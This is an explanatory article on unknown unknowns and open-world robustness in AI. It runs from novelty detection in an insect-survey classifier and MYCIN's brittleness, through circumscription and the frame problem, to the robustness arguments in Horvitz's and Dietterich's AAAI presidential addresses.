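# Unknown unknowns and the open world as a way of thinking about AI robustness

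## What an unknown unknown is

In artificial intelligence, an unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that a system's model does not contain. A known unknown is something uncertain that the system represents explicitly, usually as a probability. For example, if a weather model forecasts a 30% chance of rain but has no variable for volcanic ash, rain is a known unknown and an ash cloud is an unknown unknown. Two presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) focused on the problem of unknown unknowns in their addresses, Eric Horvitz in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008) and Thomas Dietterich in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (delivered in 2016, printed in 2017).

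Dietterich took an example from his own group at Oregon State University. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys freshwater streams every year by sampling the insects that live in them, since the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. An expert has to identify each specimen at least to genus, which is slow and tedious. The Oregon State group trained a computer vision system to do this from photographs. Its training images covered 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, with about 100 specimens from each, and it was about 90% accurate on those groups, according to Dietterich's lecture *AI in Open Worlds* (2024).

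A real net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and insects of other species. The United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the world about 76,000. The system's training was discriminative, meaning that it learned only to tell the 54 groups from one another. Such training divides the whole space of possible images into 54 regions and leaves none for anything else, so the system gives a photograph of a twig the name of an insect. The survey needs a count of each species, and each misnamed twig makes one of those counts too high.

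The group hoped that such images would fall near the borders between regions, where the classifier's confidence is low, so it tried a rule that rejected low-confidence answers. The rule had an equal error rate of more than 20%. At the cut-off where both kinds of error were equally frequent, it rejected more than a fifth of the listed insects as novel and gave more than a fifth of the novel objects one of the 54 names. Dietterich judged this error rate "unacceptably high".

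The classifier's list of names is a closed world, meaning that the list of possible objects, facts or events is taken to be complete. The phrase comes from logic and databases, where a closed-world assumption treats anything the records do not support as false. For example, if a timetable shows no train at 9:15, the assumption is that there is no train. The stream is an open world, in which things outside the system's representation can occur. If the classifier gives a 60% probability to one genus of caddisfly and 40% to another, the correct genus is a known unknown. The twig is an unknown unknown because it is not on the list. A longer list would help with twigs, but no list can be complete. AI researchers met this difficulty early on as the qualification problem. *Open-Insect*, a benchmark for recognising new species, cites an estimate that some 90% of the Earth's species are completely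 unknown.

### Two meanings of the term

The phrase has a second meaning in machine learning. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) borrowed it from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and applied it to a classifier's mistakes. They called cases where the classifier has low confidence known unknowns, and cases where it is confident and wrong unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues (2016), kept this usage but also used the term "blind spots" for regions of inputs where a model is wrong and highly confident. The separate name is useful because a model can be missing something without making a confident error, and can make a confident error when nothing is missing.

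A model can make a confident error even when the right answer is among its categories. Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a classifier of cats and dogs trained on images in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates these images perfectly, so the model may come to rely on colour alone, and it then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. The features it receives include whiskers and nose shape, which would have been enough to tell the two animals apart. Lakkaraju and colleagues trace such errors to "model incompleteness", but the gap here is in the training examples, since the model's categories and features can describe a white dog.

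The opposite case is an unlisted stonefly whose photograph falls on the border between two of the 54 groups. Confidence is low, so the rule rejects the image and an entomologist examines the specimen. The species is an unknown unknown in Dietterich's sense because it is absent from the model, but no confident error has occurred, so Attenberg and colleagues would call it a known unknown. Dietterich reports that novel items sometimes behave this way, though evidently not often enough.

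The hardest cases are both missing from the classifier's list of classes and confidently misclassified. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, a method for spotting unlisted insect species, point out that an unknown species often shares its wing shape, texture and colour with a particular known one, and that the classifier can confidently give it the known species' name. Dietterich's meaning also applies beyond classifiers. Zhu, Yang and de Carvalho (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, use the term for a state of the environment that a trial-and-error learner reaches but has never represented.

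### Four nested sets

"Unknown" here means unknown to the system. A leaf can be unknown to an insect classifier even though the people who built it know what leaves are. In a 2024 lecture, Dietterich illustrates this with four nested sets. The innermost is the task, the space of problems that the system has to handle. Next is the modelled universe, which contains everything that the system's categories and features can represent. The known universe contains everything the designers know about, and the possible universe, which is presumably unlimited, also includes everything else that could turn up.

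The Oregon State system's task and modelled universe were the same 54 groups. Dietterich calls such a system narrow and argues that ordinary supervised deep learning tends to produce narrow systems because it learns only enough features to separate the known classes. Leaves, twigs and the other described species belonged to the known universe, while a species that no biologist has described belongs only to the possible universe. Both are unknown unknowns to the classifier, but they call for different remedies. The designers could have photographed leaves and added a 55th class, but nobody could have trained a chest X-ray classifier on COVID-19 in 2015. Dietterich's other example is the Onewheel, a single-wheeled motorised board that did not exist when the first driverless cars were being developed.

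Foundation models, which are very large and trained on general data, change this picture. Dietterich draws their modelled universe as nearly identical to the known universe, but cautions that what they have learned may be unreliable. The possible universe remains the same. People can also reintroduce a closed list through the way they use such a model. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, vision-language models still "exhibit closed-set biases due to their limited query sets". If a user supplies 54 insect names and takes the best match, a twig again gets the name of an insect, however much the model has learned about twigs.

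### New classes and other kinds of change

New classes are one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If x is an image and y its correct label, the training data come from some joint distribution P(x, y), and the guarantees of learning theory hold only when later data come from the same distribution. The class frequencies P(y) may change, as when a wet year favours one species, or a known class may look different, as with the white dog. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. A new class is a more drastic change because the correct y is not among the training labels.

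If a known species has become twice as common, reweighting the model's probabilities can correct much of the resulting error because the model still has a label for that species, but reweighting cannot produce the right name for a species without a label. An operator can detect a general drift, after some delay, by comparing a recent batch of images with an earlier one, but has to catch each novel specimen individually.

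In practice, these changes occur together. For *AquaMonitor*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) photographed 43,189 small invertebrates from the routine monitoring of Finnish lakes. In an easy version of the task, they pooled two years of specimens and kept the 42 groups that had at least 50 examples, and their best models identified 98.8% correctly. In the realistic version, they trained on everything from 2021 and tested on 2022, and the best accuracy fell to 88.2%. That figure covers only the 85 groups that occurred in both years, so the 24 groups that were new in 2022 don't explain the drop. It was caused by very rare groups, lakes and sampling sites that only partly overlapped between the years, and changes in how common each group was. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the largest group, the midge family Chironomidae, went from about one specimen in eight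 to more than one in three. The classifier misidentified all 86 test specimens of the mayfly group *Cloeon*, although it had been trained to identify that group.

The 24 new groups accounted for 72 of the 18,279 test specimens. A system can therefore lose a tenth of its accuracy to shifts among familiar classes and still have the separate problem of finding those 72 specimens.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

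Finding them starts with a number. The last stage of a typical neural network classifier takes a list of feature values z₁, z₂, … that the earlier layers have computed from the image, and gives each class k a raw score, called a logit:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

The weights wⱼₖ come from training. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

The sum in the denominator covers only the listed classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these". The formula therefore describes a closed world. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.976, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −3, although each is 3 lower.

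An anomaly score measures how unlike the training data an input appears. The simplest one uses the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, took the largest softmax probability and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline as "nontrivial to surpass". Other scores use the logits themselves, or the distance to the nearest training examples.

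Whatever score A(x) the system uses, it raises an alarm and rejects the input if A(x) is greater than a threshold τ; otherwise the classifier gives its answer. The false alarm rate is the share of known-class inputs that the system flags as novel, and the detection rate is the share of novel-class inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Dietterich reports a test on a standard letter-recognition dataset in which the anomaly detector trained only on the letters A and B, so C to Z were novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

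The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one. Suppose two novel insects score 0.9 and 0.4, and three known ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The novel insect scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Finnish invertebrates, common anomaly scores computed from the classifiers' outputs had AUROCs from about 0.69 to 0.82.

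Neither AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common novel inputs are, but the work that a detector creates does. Take 1,000 specimens from a stream, of which 10% are novel, and a detector with the 20% equal error rate of the Oregon State system:

| | Flagged as novel | Passed to the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Novel | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

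An entomologist who checks all 260 alarms finds that 80 of them, or 31%, are real. Another 20 novel specimens are counted under the wrong names. The share of real alarms falls quickly as novel specimens become rarer. At the proportion in the Finnish test, 72 in 18,279, the same error rates would produce about 3,640 false alarms and 58 true ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

Misses are also hard to count when they are rare. Attenberg and colleagues consider a filter that correctly classifies 95% of web pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, when fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. A reviewer sampling pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one page of hate speech that the filter had missed, and those pages would include around 1,000 false alarms.

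For this reason some researchers also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the detection rate. This area does depend on how common novel inputs are, and for a detector that guesses at random it roughly equals their share of the test inputs. The two measures can differ widely. On insect images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, Tan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.961 for their method and a precision–recall area of 0.388. Another detector in the same comparison had a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.909 but a precision–recall area of 0.059, which means that about one alarm in seventeen was real, averaged over all detection rates.

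## Why expert systems failed outside their domain

The insect classifier learned its closed list from photographs, but people wrote the lists for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s by hand. An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject to individual cases. The best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to advise physicians on bacterial infections. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the project, MYCIN's two main parts were a knowledge base, made up mostly of if-then rules, and an inference engine, which chained the rules together.

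One MYCIN rule in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* concerns an organism that the laboratory has not identified with certainty. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9.

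MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards from a goal. To choose a drug, it needed the organism's identity, so it prompted the physician for it. If the laboratory had not yet identified the organism, the program looked for rules with conclusions about the identity, then for the facts those rules required, and so on until it reached questions the physician could answer. In 1975 it had 200 rules and 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient had a fever. It could identify only organisms on a fixed list. Shortliffe wrote that the parameters would describe a patient completely only if they covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

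### MYCIN's advice on cholera

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used MYCIN to explain what expert systems lacked. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) rated MYCIN above medical students, interns and practising physicians within its domain, and level with specialists. But when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that the likely cause of death would be fluid loss from damage to the intestines.

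This mistake happened because MYCIN did not represent what happens to a patient. McCarthy listed the program's ontology, meaning the set of things its variables could stand for. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but neither illness nor death. The rules led from findings to a treatment without predicting the treatment's effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but put only their conclusions into the rules. MYCIN did have a crude defence against unlisted organisms. Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, was understood only after the program was finished, and a user who typed in a new name of this kind got the reply "unrecognized response". That check did not prevent this mistake because the program recognised cholera.

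McCarthy called such systems brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. The certainty factors did not help with the second fault, because they measured how strongly the existing rules supported a conclusion and did not account for missing rules. McCarthy did not think this made MYCIN useless, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. In the discussion after the lecture, he said it was unclear whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, because the physician was supposed to supply it.

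A programmer could have added a rule about fluids for cholera, but the next omission would have needed another rule. McCarthy had argued since the 1970s that this process has no end.

### The qualification, frame and ramification problems

The qualification problem is that no finite list can include every condition an action needs to succeed. To start, a car needs fuel and a charged battery, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it, which drivers rarely check. Thielscher (1996) points out in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that even a driver who checked could not rule out someone blocking the pipe while the driver walks to the front door. A program that had to verify every condition before acting would never act, and its programmers could not think of every condition to include.

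The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. A program using ordinary logic cannot deduce that he is still awake unless someone has written an axiom saying that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, a programmer might need almost 5,000 such axioms.

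The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. Pushing a potato into a tailpipe moves the potato, but it also clogs the pipe, which stops the engine from starting and may make the driver late for work. Including all of these consequences in the action's description is as hopeless as listing all its preconditions. Dietterich cites the qualification and ramification problems as the reason nobody can simply build a complete model of the world.

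### Circumscription

McCarthy's formal reply was a method for assuming that nothing unusual is going on. He introduced it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who have to cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. He imagines a listener who proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told there is no bridge, the listener suggests a helicopter. When given the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it. Such possibilities are endless, and instead of ruling them out one at a time, people assume that the only relevant objects are those that the story and common knowledge require.

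Circumscription turns this habit into logic. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a single predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". For the car, the axioms might be:

Starts(s) ↔ TurnKey(s) ∧ ¬Ab(s)

Potato(s) → Ab(s)

FlatBattery(s) → Ab(s)

Here s is an occasion, such as Monday morning. In the first line, the engine starts if and only if the driver turns the key and nothing is abnormal. The other two lines list some things that count as abnormal, and a programmer can add more later without changing the first line.

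Suppose the program knows only that the driver turns the key on Monday. Ordinary logic cannot conclude that the car starts, because the axioms are also true in a world where something is wrong. Circumscription discards such worlds by requiring that the set of abnormal things be as small as the axioms allow:

A(Ab, Z) ∧ ¬∃Ab′, Z′ [A(Ab′, Z′) ∧ Ab′ ⊂ Ab]

A stands for the axioms and known facts, and Z for the other predicates, which may change while Ab shrinks. The formula is true when A holds and no way of satisfying A makes a strictly smaller set of things abnormal. On Monday that set can be empty, with no potato, a charged battery and an engine that starts. This rules out every world with an abnormality, so the program concludes that the car will start.

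If the program then learns that there is a potato in the tailpipe, the second axiom implies that Monday is abnormal. The smallest possible set now contains Monday, so the program concludes that the car will not start. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Circumscription is non-monotonic. It still assumes that the known abnormalities are the only ones, but the program can withdraw that assumption. McCarthy regarded the assumption as a convention in a puzzle but only a hypothesis at a real river.

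### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped to solve the frame problem in the same way, by assuming that facts persist unless something is abnormal. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, tested this on a simple story in which a person is alive and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to staying alive. Every fact persists through every event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. The axioms specify no effects for waiting.

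The person should die, but the axioms allow two histories with a minimal set of abnormalities:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | shooting ends the person's life |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | waiting unloads the gun |

In the second history, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason, so the shot is harmless and there is no abnormality of a death. Each history has one abnormality, and neither history's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription keeps both. It therefore supports only the conclusion that the person is either alive or dead at the end. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two rival systems, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. They concluded that the circumscription axioms are usually "hopefully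 harmless decorations to the actual theory".

Suppose an agent puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. The sensible prediction is that the first action works and the second fails. But Thielscher showed that the axioms also allow the reverse, in which the first action fails for an unstated reason, such as the potato being too heavy, and the car then starts. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* gives a similar example with a robot, glue and toy blocks, in which no action is possible in every minimal model, which "leaves our robot paralyzed".

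One early repair, by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, because the death comes after the wait. But Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. The rule also fails when an action has more than one possible outcome. Thielscher considers a car parked in a street where somebody sometimes stuffs potatoes into tailpipes. After a wait, the agent should predict that the car may or may not start, rather than assume that the tailpipe is clear.

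Later solutions took causes into account. Thielscher treats "this action is blocked" as a fact that can change over time. The program assumes that it is false at first and becomes true only if some event makes it true. Putting a potato in the pipe causes the engine to be blocked, but nothing causes the potato to be too heavy, so the program rules out the unwanted history in which it is. In 2001 he wrote that more than one satisfactory solution to the technical frame problem existed.

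These solutions make a program reason correctly about the causes it can represent, but they do not supply the missing ones. Thielscher's theory calls an action's failure "miraculous" when the agent has excluded every cause it can represent, and he attributes such failures to the agent's partial knowledge of the world. *On Action Theory Change* (2014) lets the engineer state rules for when an action is possible and accepts that the rules may be incomplete, rather than adopting a general solution to the qualification problem. It gives the example of a robot that cannot buy a drink because its arm has rusted.

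### More knowledge, or learning

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought that the main problem was that expert systems had too little knowledge. A person who meets something unexpected can fall back on general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject, but an expert system can do neither. Lenat's favourite illustration was a skin-disease diagnosis program that is asked about a rusty car. Because it lacks the knowledge that cars are not alive, it asks whether there are spots on the body and what colour they are, and then diagnoses measles.

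Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to supply the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked. His staff wrote down in a formal language facts that every adult knows but that are too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, for example that people stay dead once they have died. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000, the knowledge base held more than 20 million assertions, and the work was still going on.

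Judgements of Cyc have mostly been harsh. The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a catastrophic failure because it needed endless additions by hand and could not improve by itself. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were more sympathetic to its aims, complained in a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could and could not do. This gap is serious because Cyc was meant to overcome brittleness, and only tests on cases its builders had not foreseen could show whether it did. Lenat continued to defend Cyc, arguing in a 2023 paper with Marcus that its explicit chains of reasoning could make language models more trustworthy.

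Even a successful Cyc would have dealt with only part of the problem. In terms of Dietterich's nested sets, it would have expanded the modelled universe towards the known universe. With enough work, people could have added knowledge about dehydration to MYCIN, but in 1975 they could not have added Legionella because it had not yet been identified.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, proposed a different solution in his 1986 essay *Escaping Brittleness*. He kept the if-then rules but had the program learn them. In his "classifier systems", each rule's condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s, where # matches either digit, so 1#0 matches both 100 and 110. Rules that match the current situation compete by bidding a share of their strength, and more specific rules bid more. Each winner transfers its bid to the earlier rules that helped activate it, and rules that are active when a reward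 arrives gain strength. Useful chains of rules therefore grow stronger over time. A genetic algorithm then replaces weak rules with new ones made by recombining parts of strong rules.

This handles exceptions without anyone listing them in advance. A broad rule covers the usual case, and when it fails often enough in some circumstance, a narrower rule for that circumstance can arise and outbid it. But the system has to fail first, which is acceptable in a game but less so with a cholera patient. It also has to be able to represent what distinguishes the exception from the usual case. McCarthy made this point about an earlier learning program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of his 1984 lecture. The program tuned numerical parameters, but some good play depended on recognising a kind of strategic situation, and no setting of the parameters corresponded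 to it. Holland's systems likewise cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same string of digits, whatever the rules learn.

### The probabilists' reply

Another group of researchers, led by Judea Pearl, wanted to summarise the exceptions instead of listing them. In Dietterich's description, their method is to choose the variables whose values are uncertain, define a joint probability distribution over them, and then update it on whatever the system observes. For the car, a designer lists the main causes of failure and adds a small "leak" probability λ₀ for all the others together. If each cause i that is present stops the engine with probability λᵢ, independently of the rest, then:

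P(no start) = 1 − (1 − λ₀) ∏ᵢ (1 − λᵢ)

The product covers only the listed causes that are present. Suppose that a flat battery stops the car 95% of the time and that unlisted causes stop it once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of failure is then 0.001 with a good battery and about 0.95 with a flat one. The 0.001 covers potatoes in the tailpipe, rusted parts and any other cause nobody thought of. The system doesn't have to check for them, and it never gives the car a 100% chance of starting.

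This works well as long as unlisted causes remain about as common as they were when the designer chose the number. But the system can't respond to evidence about them. If the driver sees a child push a potato into the tailpipe, the probability of failure should jump to nearly 1, but it stays at 0.001 because the model has no variable for potatoes and so can't use the observation. The leak accounts for unlisted causes as a group, which makes their existence a known unknown, but each particular cause is still an unknown unknown.

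McCarthy had raised a related objection in 1980. Probabilities need a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes, but people usually settle on the ordinary reading of a situation before they have thought of the sea monster. In his later paper he added that circumscription needs no fixed set of possibilities and still works when nobody can get the probabilities, though he conceded that ordinary probabilities would be fine if they were available. Circumscription excludes an abnormality until the facts require it, so it gives the same answer for a risk of one in ten as for one in a million. Probability can distinguish these risks, but only for outcomes that somebody has included in the sample space.

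Horvitz had built probabilistic systems for medical diagnosis, but in his 2008 address he said that such systems were still relatively closed. Their designers had chosen the variables and possible values in advance, so a system that assigns probabilities to 60 diseases cannot consider a 61st.

### From rules to learned classifiers

The insect classifier shares MYCIN's central weakness, since its confidence doesn't account for what the model leaves out. Both systems also need a person to supply common sense. A physician using MYCIN would know that cholera patients need fluids, but an automated stream survey may have nobody looking at the photographs.

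The physician using MYCIN did the recognising and gave the program names. A name is either on a list or not, so MYCIN could print "unrecognized response" when a name wasn't on its list. If none of its rules applied, it drew no conclusion. A neural network that classifies images receives pixels and gives every photograph a name from its list, even if the photograph shows something that isn't on the list, such as a twig. In this respect the neural network is more closed than MYCIN, because it has no step at which an input can fail to match.

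Learning removed much of the work of handling variation within the known classes. Nobody has to write a rule for a stonefly with a missing leg or a blurred wing, because the network learns from examples how much such things matter. But an engineer could read MYCIN's rules and see that none mentioned fluids, whereas a trained network's features have no such labels, so people usually find its gaps only by testing it on the right inputs.

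The frame and ramification problems hardly arise for a system that only names insects, because it does not predict the effects of actions. They do arise for a system that has to plan. A robot that learned its model of the world from experience can still encounter something the model leaves out, such as a potato in a car's tailpipe.

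## The argument of the two presidential addresses

A robot that plans has to act before anyone can list everything that might go wrong. Horvitz and Dietterich both treated this as normal for AI systems and asked how they could still act well. Horvitz proposed a broad research programme. Eight years later, Dietterich made a more focused argument and gathered eight existing ideas that might help.

### Horvitz's open world

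Logicians already used an open-world assumption, under which a statement may be true even if nobody knows it. If a timetable shows no 9:15 train, for example, there may still be one. Horvitz widened the term to cover methods designed on the assumption that their representations and inferences are incomplete. The wider sense fits MYCIN's mistake with cholera, because the program could not express that the patient would die of fluid loss.

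Horvitz traced the incompleteness to a difference in scale between a simple reasoner, with limited memory and time, and a complex world. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, illustrated this with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated mainly because the beach is. The ant has no map and may be following a few simple rules. Simon thought limited agents settle for an action that is good enough. Horvitz aimed for bounded optimality, which means doing as well as possible within the limits on memory and time.

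For example, a program that keeps computing may find a better action, but waiting has a cost:

value of further computation = expected improvement in the action − cost of the delay

The program should keep computing while this value is positive, and then act. Horvitz described a system for urgent medical decisions that narrowed its upper and lower bounds on a probability until more precision was no longer worth the wait, and then recommended treating the patient for respiratory failure at once. But such a program cannot estimate the benefit of considering a diagnosis that its model leaves out.

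That gap leads to the most relevant of Horvitz's challenge problems, framing. Somebody has to decide which objects, relationships and goals belong in a decision model, and he wanted systems to make and revise that choice themselves. One partial answer was to build a small model for each situation from a large store of general rules. If someone's blood pressure is 144/90, the program retrieves the rules about blood pressure and hypertension and ignores the rest. Another was BLOG, a language by Brian Milch and colleagues for probabilistic models in which the number of objects is itself uncertain. A BLOG model can represent uncertainty about whether two radar blips come from one aircraft or two, but a person still has to specify that aircraft exist.

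Other challenges concerned how a system should divide its effort over years of use. It might interrupt someone to ask for a label because the answer will help for years, or use idle time to prepare for problems it is likely to face. Horvitz also wanted systems to model their own competence and detect unexpected events. He gave the example of Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, which got stuck on an embankment and spun its wheels until they smoked.

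Horvitz favoured contests that made such failures visible. In one, robots had to search an unfamiliar room for items on a list, such as a scientific calculator, a marzipan chocolate bar and a DVD of *Shrek*, and could look them up on the web. His group's traffic service, ClearFlow, was already running in 72 North American cities. It estimated speeds on some 60 million streets every few minutes, including streets without sensors. Those speeds are known unknowns, since the system has a variable for each one. Horvitz had working methods for known unknowns but mostly research problems for unknown unknowns.

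### Dietterich's premises

Dietterich's argument has five steps:

1. AI is about to take on work in which mistakes can kill people or cause catastrophic damage.
2. Nobody can build a complete model of the world.
3. A complete model would be undesirable anyway, because a more complex model needs more data to learn.
4. Every AI system therefore acts on an incomplete model.
5. High-stakes systems therefore need ways of coping with what their models leave out.

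Dietterich's argument began with a forecast. He expected AI to move into driving, surgery, stock trading, the power grid and weapons, and he cited rapid progress, such as the fall in the error rate of Google's speech recogniser from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015. He was right about driving at least, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. He thought a treaty should ban offensive autonomous weapons.

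The second step rests on the qualification and ramification problems, which show that a list of relevant conditions has no natural end, but not that the missing conditions matter. A lift controller leaves out almost everything about the world and still works well, because the building shields it from most of what it leaves out. So the fifth step also requires the omitted things to be common or harmful enough to worry about, which depends on the application. The insect survey meets this requirement because nets routinely contain leaves and twigs. In surgery, a single rare event may be harmful enough to meet it.

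The third step uses a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

*Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a later version of the talk, calls this formula the "fundamental theorem of machine learning" and concludes that when data are scarce, "we must deliberately oversimplify our models". The formula summarises upper bounds on error, which can be far above the actual error. Deep networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples and still do well on new data. Some bounds don't involve complexity at all. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) derives one for a classifier simpler than a deep network by treating new data as slightly shifted copies of the training data.

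Even if the formula is right, it permits a complex model when there is enough data, as with foundation models. The third step is therefore the weakest, but the argument does not need it, because the fourth step follows from the second.

### Three periods and the trouble with optimisation

Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. In the period of known knowns, from 1958 to 1984, programs proved theorems, played chess and planned in toy worlds where every fact was available. The best move could be uncertain, but only because the program had not finished computing. The period of known unknowns began around 1980 with Pearl's probabilistic methods and was still going on when Dietterich spoke. He believed a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun.

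Dietterich's history is accurate for most researchers, but some had worked on unmodelled phenomena much earlier. McCarthy published circumscription in 1980, towards the end of the first period, to deal with obstacles that a problem statement doesn't mention, such as a leaky boat or a sea monster. Dietterich himself cites a 1955 paper on detecting when a data source has changed.

He also argued that optimisation, the standard way of stating problems in computer science, is not robust. The best solution often lies on the boundary of what the model allows, which he described as "precisely where the model is most likely to be incorrect". Suppose a boat can carry 1,000 kg and each sack of grain weighs 10 kg. The optimum is 100 sacks, which would overload the boat if each sack really weighed 10.1 kg. With 90 sacks, the same mistake would be harmless. In this example, the model is no more likely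 to be wrong at 100 sacks than at 90, but an error does more damage at 100.

His stronger wording fits machine learning better. If a program tries thousands of models and keeps the one that best fits the training data, it tends to pick one that fits partly by luck. That model then does worse on new data, which is called overfitting.

Dietterich contrasted this with biology. In his view, evolution optimises no objective, and organisms survive without complete or even very accurate models of their surroundings. Populations are diverse and spread out, and many organisms have several chemical pathways for making the same essential molecule. These are useful hints for engineers, but natural selection only tests organisms against threats that actually occur, and most species that ever lived are extinct. A population can also recover after losing many members, but losses on that scale would be unacceptable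 in a fleet of cars.

### Four ideas for known unknowns

Dietterich's first four ideas keep optimisation but make it more cautious. The first is **robust optimisation**, which looks for the best solution against an adversary who can alter the model's numbers. Suppose each sack may weigh up to 1 kg more than its label. An adversary who can make every sack heavier forces the planner down to 90 sacks. This is safe but wasteful, because it is unlikely that all the labels are wrong by the full amount. The remedy is to give the adversary a budget B:

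maximise over x the minimum over δ of J(x; δ), subject to Σᵢ δᵢ ≤ B

Here x is the plan, J is its value and the δᵢ are the changes to the model's numbers. If the total extra weight of the sacks is at most 20 kg, the planner can load 98 sacks. Solving the problem for several budgets shows how much value the plan loses at each degree of safety. When the problem is linear, as it is here, and linear constraints describe the uncertainty, the robust version is still linear and easy to solve. The guarantee is exact as long as the real errors stay within the budget.

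The second idea is **regularisation**, which adds a penalty for complexity when a program learns from data. Almost all machine learning uses some form of it to prevent overfitting. Xu and colleagues proved that for one classifier, the linear support vector machine, this penalty is robust optimisation in disguise. The classifier separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with a flat boundary given by weights w and an offset b. Training minimises:

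c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term is the penalty and the sum is the loss. A training point adds nothing to the loss if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and adds more the further it lies on the wrong side. The penalty can be replaced by an adversary who shifts each point xᵢ by δᵢ, with a total budget Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. Moving a point by a distance d raises the loss by at most d‖w‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖ in total. It can reach this maximum by using the whole budget to push one misclassified point further the wrong way. The worst-case loss is therefore the original loss plus c‖w‖, which is the regularised objective.

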